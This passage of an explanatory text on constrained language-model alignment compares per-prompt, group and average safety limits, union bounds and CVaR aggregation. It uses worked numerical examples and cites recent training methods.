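Pandit and colleagues avoid a limit on every response because, they argue, it would require searching all possible responses for the worst violation, and optimizing against that maximum would be brittle. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many earlier methods switched to expected cost to make training feasible.

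A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, however small, so a limit on every response can't hold exactly if any harmful response exists. The usual training method, which subtracts the constraint from the objective with an adjustable weight, also fails. Its guarantee generally requires that some model be strictly below the limit (*Slater's condition*), but the mean of $\max(C,0)$ is never negative, so no model can be below a limit of zero. Peng and colleagues therefore use a penalty weight that only increases, up to a cap.

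In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether per-case limits are too brittle in practice. They set a minimum probability of refusal for each unsafe training prompt and a maximum for each safe one. Each prompt had its own penalty weight, which rose while the model violated that prompt's limit.

In the safety test, the mean violation among the worst 5% of cases was 0.09, compared with 0.31 under an average constraint. The model also stayed closer to the helpful model it was supposed to imitate. Refusing all the unsafe test prompts reduced its helpfulness score by 5%, compared with 9% under the average constraint. In a separate search-ranking task, tightening the average constraint didn't get rid of the largest violations.

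These results are strong evidence against the claim that per-case limits are impractical, at least for models of up to about 7 billion parameters. But the limits apply to the probability of a refusal on each training prompt, so they don't cover every response, and only testing can show how well they carry over to new prompts.

Per-case limits are also sensitive to bad data, because one mislabeled prompt can make a constraint impossible to meet, whereas it would hardly change a mean. Hounie and colleagues therefore let each prompt exceed its limit by an amount $u_i$, and add a penalty of $\beta$ times the mean of $u_i^2$. Exceeding one limit by 10 then adds the same penalty as exceeding 100 limits by 1 each, which discourages large violations more than a chance constraint does. The allowance has to be small, however. With strict limits, 96% of responses to a second set of test prompts were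 harmless, but this fell to 77% with $\beta=20$ and 60% with $\beta=10$.

### Protecting each person or everyone at once

A probability limit can apply to each person separately or to the whole group at once. Let $A_i$ be the event that person $i$ comes to harm during a year. The two limits are

$$P(A_i)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(A_i\text{ happens for at least one } i)\le\varepsilon.$$

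They differ only in the order of "for every person" and "with high probability", but the difference is enormous. If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk, every individual limit of one in a million holds. But the probability that somebody comes to harm is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}\approx1-\frac1e\approx63\%.$$

To limit the probability that anyone is harmed, an engineer can use the *union bound*:

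$$P(A_1\cup\dots\cup A_N)\le\sum_{i=1}^N P(A_i).$$

Limiting each person's risk to one in 100 million is enough to keep the chance of any harm among a million people at or below 1%, because that chance cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks. The Bonferroni correction, which adjusts for testing many subgroups, relies on the same inequality.

The union bound holds even if the risks are connected, but it can be far too pessimistic. For the original one-in-a-million risks, it gives 100% as the upper limit on the probability that anyone is harmed in a year. If a single failure would harm all million people at once, the true probability is only one in a million. If every failure harms exactly one person and no two happen in the same year, the probability is 100%. The expected number of people harmed is one a year in all of these cases.

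A specification that limits the chance of anyone being harmed still needs a limit on each person's risk. In a population of one million, a 1% limit on the chance of any harm would allow one person to face a 1% risk while the other 999,999 face none.

### The tail of an average

CVaR has a similar problem, because it matters whether the specification averages over people before or after taking the tail. Suppose that a town has 1,000 residents and its water system harms exactly one of them every day. Let $H_i$ be 1 if resident $i$ is harmed on a given day and 0 if not. A specification could limit any of these quantities, where the tail is the worst 5% of days:

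$$\text{CVaR}\Big(\frac1N\sum_i H_i\Big)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_i\text{CVaR}(H_i)\;\le\;\max_i\,\text{CVaR}(H_i).$$

| Who is harmed each day | CVaR of the average | Average of the CVaRs | Highest CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same resident | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| A resident chosen at random | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The average harm is the same every day, so its worst days are no worse than the others and the CVaR in the first column is the same for both systems. Averaging the residents' separate CVaRs is worse, because it makes the system that harms the same person every day look 20 times safer than the other. Only a limit on the highest individual CVaR protects that person.

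Risk-averse training of language models can have this flaw. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an objective that takes the worst fraction of responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. This objective would give a better score to a model that always fails on one prompt in 1,000 than to a model that fails on every prompt once in 1,000 attempts, if the failures are equally bad. The method of Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues pools the responses to all prompts before taking the worst fraction, so it gives these two models the same score.

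The tail objective can still be much better than an average. Liu, Wu and colleagues found that training a very small language model on the worst 10% of responses to each prompt, rather than the worst 90%, raised the mean harmlessness score of the worst fifth from 5.6 to 8.5 (higher is safer).

### What stricter limits cost

Expected cost remains popular partly because controlling it takes little computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) limits expected cost without retraining the model. The method generates several responses to each prompt and chooses the one with the highest helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times cost. Raising $\lambda$ never raises the expected cost in the ideal version of this problem, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the right value. By contrast, a constraint for each training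 prompt requires a separate weight for each one, and Entesari and Fazlyab's method takes roughly twice as long per training step as ordinary fine-tuning.

Stricter limits also need more data. The CVaR of the worst 1% of 1,000 responses is the average of only ten losses, so raising one of them from 5 to 50 raises the CVaR by 4.5. If about 300 clean cases can support a 1% limit, as with subgroups, a limit of one in 100 million would need about 300 million.

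The number of cases needed also depends on whether the 1% limit applies to the average over 1,000 prompts or to each prompt separately. Those 300 cases are enough for the average. Limiting each prompt separately requires about 990 clean responses per prompt, or 990,000 in total, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Limits for groups

A separate limit for each group is often a workable compromise:

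$$P(C>0\mid g)\le\alpha_g\quad\text{for every group } g.$$

With 20 groups of prompts and a 1% limit, the evaluator needs about 600 clean cases per group, or 12,000 in total. That is 40 times as many as one overall limit requires, but about an eightieth of the number needed to check 1,000 prompts separately. A developer can also set a lower $\alpha_g$ for prompts where a bad answer is more dangerous, such as those about drug doses.

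The limit should apply to each group's unsafe share, because a limit on each group's mean cost can still let safe responses offset unsafe ones within the group. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the first example cover ten topics equally. If all 100 unsafe responses concern one topic, that topic has a mean cost of 5 and fails. If each topic has ten unsafe responses, every topic has a mean cost of −0.4 and passes.

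Group limits work best when the members of a group face similar risks, each group has enough cases to test, and the system can't move a case into a more lenient group. They still leave some cases unprotected, since a prompt that makes up 1% of its group can fail every time without exceeding a 1% limit. For a few especially dangerous actions, such as opening a valve that would release untreated water, a developer may be able to check every case. Software can block the action whenever the system proposes it, so no one has to estimate how often that will happen.
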